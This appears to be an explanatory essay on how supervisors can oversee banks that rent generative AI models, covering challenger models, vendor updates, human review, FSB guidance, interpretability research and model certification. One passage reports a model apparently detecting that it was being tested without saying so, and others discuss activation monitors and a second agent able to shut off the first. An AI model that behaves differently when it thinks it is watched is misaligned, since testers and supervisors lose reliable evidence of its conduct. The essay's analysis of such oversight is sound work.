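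The Systemic Risk Centre essay reports that leading institutions run a second, "challenger" model on the same cases as the main model and compare the answers. If the main model wrongly clears 50 suspicious customers and the challenger also clears 30 of them, the comparison will reveal only the other 20 mistakes.

Impressive results may also rest on very little evidence. The same essay describes a student's experiment in which ChatGPT picked shares in small companies, starting with $100. After about two months the portfolio had gained 26.9%, compared with 4.8% for the index it was trying to beat. Hsu uses the prompt to illustrate an agent that could research and trade with no further human involvement, and for which existing rules are unsuitable. The gain is weak evidence of how such an agent would perform, because one small portfolio could easily beat the index by luck over two months.

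### Models that change after the test

Vendors can change a model after a bank has tested it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that fully validating generative AI tools before use is nearly impossible, partly because vendors continuously update the most advanced models.

A bank can reduce this problem if the vendor lets it stay on a fixed version long enough to rerun its tests on the next one. It should compare the results case by case. If the old version gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 948, the update may have corrected 30 mistakes but introduced 32 others, perhaps all affecting the same type of customer.

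An update to the model can also undo a repair. A bank usually cannot alter a model it rents, so it has to change the prompts, documents or limits around the model instead. If staff reworded a prompt to suit the old version, the new version may respond to it differently. The bank should therefore keep testing for every past failure.

### Human review

Banks may try to catch the remaining mistakes by having a person approve each output, which is called keeping a human in the loop. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for financial regulation, have doubts about this approach. The executives suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

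Their doubts have practical grounds. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 recommendations a week and 20 are wrong. Spending three minutes on each draft would take 50 hours, and a reviewer who finds an error in only one draft out of 50 may stop reading carefully. The bank can test its reviewers by planting known errors among the drafts. If they catch only 20 of 50 planted errors, they are probably also missing many real ones.

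In its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB still called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk AI uses, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. For example, a bank might require approval for payments above $10,000 or to new recipients. If these triggers selected 40 of 1,000 payments, reviewers could spend more than an hour on each in the same 50 hours, but they would miss any mistakes in the other 960.

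According to the law firm Freshfields, the FSB identifies six forms of human oversight, including approving every decision and stepping in only for exceptions. Regulation Tomorrow reports that under the FSB's June draft, the right oversight would depend partly on how autonomous and explainable the system was. Opaque systems are harder to oversee because a reviewer who cannot see the reasons for a decision has less to check.

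The Express Tribune reports that the FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans. The Systemic Risk Centre essay had mentioned managing agents like employees as a possible starting point. Permissions and supervision are useful for both employees and agents, but a manager can usually guess how a sensible clerk will handle an unusual request and has less basis for predicting what an agent will do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes AI models behaving unexpectedly even in test environments.

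### What researchers can see inside language models

Hsu was right that a complete explanation of a language model was not close. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these work together. This has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on research that could improve safety now or within 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025.

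Partial explanations have become more useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the original's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. A close reconstruction suggests that the description contains much of the relevant information.

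Anthropic used this method before releasing its Claude Opus 4.6 model and found cases where the model had apparently detected that it was being tested without indicating this in its text. Detection makes test results less reliable, because a model that detects a test may behave differently in normal use. Banks can make detection less likely by testing with old customer files instead of obviously invented ones.

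The descriptions may still be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, because its written reasoning may reveal less.

Some researchers are more optimistic about explaining how models work. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the small computing units in a network, even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that changing a fact in a model's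 output usually requires changing many neurons. So a supervisor who knew what each neuron did might still not know why the model had cleared the bakery.

A bank that only sends prompts to a vendor and receives text back also cannot use tools that read a model's internal activity. The vendor can use them, and so could a bank that runs an open model on its own computers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for popular open models.

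### What to require of a bank that rents its model

A supervisor cannot reasonably require a bank to explain how a rented model works when even the model's developers do not fully understand it. But it could require the bank to record the steps behind important decisions and show that its staff can use these records. An examiner could plant ten faults in a copy of the system, such as a wrong definition or a missing document, and see how many the staff find and fix. This would directly test whether the bank meets Hsu's standard, at least for those kinds of faults.

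The supervisor could also expect the bank to know which version of the model it is using, rerun its tests after every change and have a way to continue without the vendor. The first two require notice of changes, which a small bank may be unable to negotiate. The Systemic Risk Centre essay suggests considering the approach used in cloud computing, where suppliers and customers divide responsibilities. A vendor might be responsible for the model and the bank for its prompts and data. They would still have to agree on who is responsible when an update makes a previously reliable prompt fail.

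Kelly's *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* recommends pairing an AI agent with a second agent that can challenge it and shut it off if necessary. The bank would also report which decisions the second agent had challenged or stopped. An examiner should not treat a lack of interventions as proof of safety, since the second agent may have missed the same problems as the main one. The bank could test this by giving the main agent a forged invoice and checking whether the second agent stops the payment.

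Kelly, a consultant and former senior regulator, points out that banks remain accountable for vendors' AI even though vendors do not disclose their training data or algorithms. Kelly proposes a non-profit body that would examine this information in confidence and certify the models. Each bank would still test its own use of the model but would have less work to do. The FDIC sought comments on a similar idea in 2020.

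A certifier could examine a model once for hundreds of banks and, if vendors agreed, use tools that read its internal activity. But the certifier would have to keep up with frequent updates, and any flaw it missed could affect every bank that relied on the certificate. A general certificate for a language model could create false confidence, as AAA ratings did before 2008, so the certifier would need to specify which version and use it had tested.

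If the vendor refuses to give notice of changes or the bank cannot trace mistakes, the supervisor could restrict what the bank uses the model for. The bank might still use it to draft internal summaries that staff can check against the originals. It should not use the model to decide which loan applicants to refuse, because the model's written reasoning may not contain the real reasons for a refusal and the bank would have no reliable way to find them.
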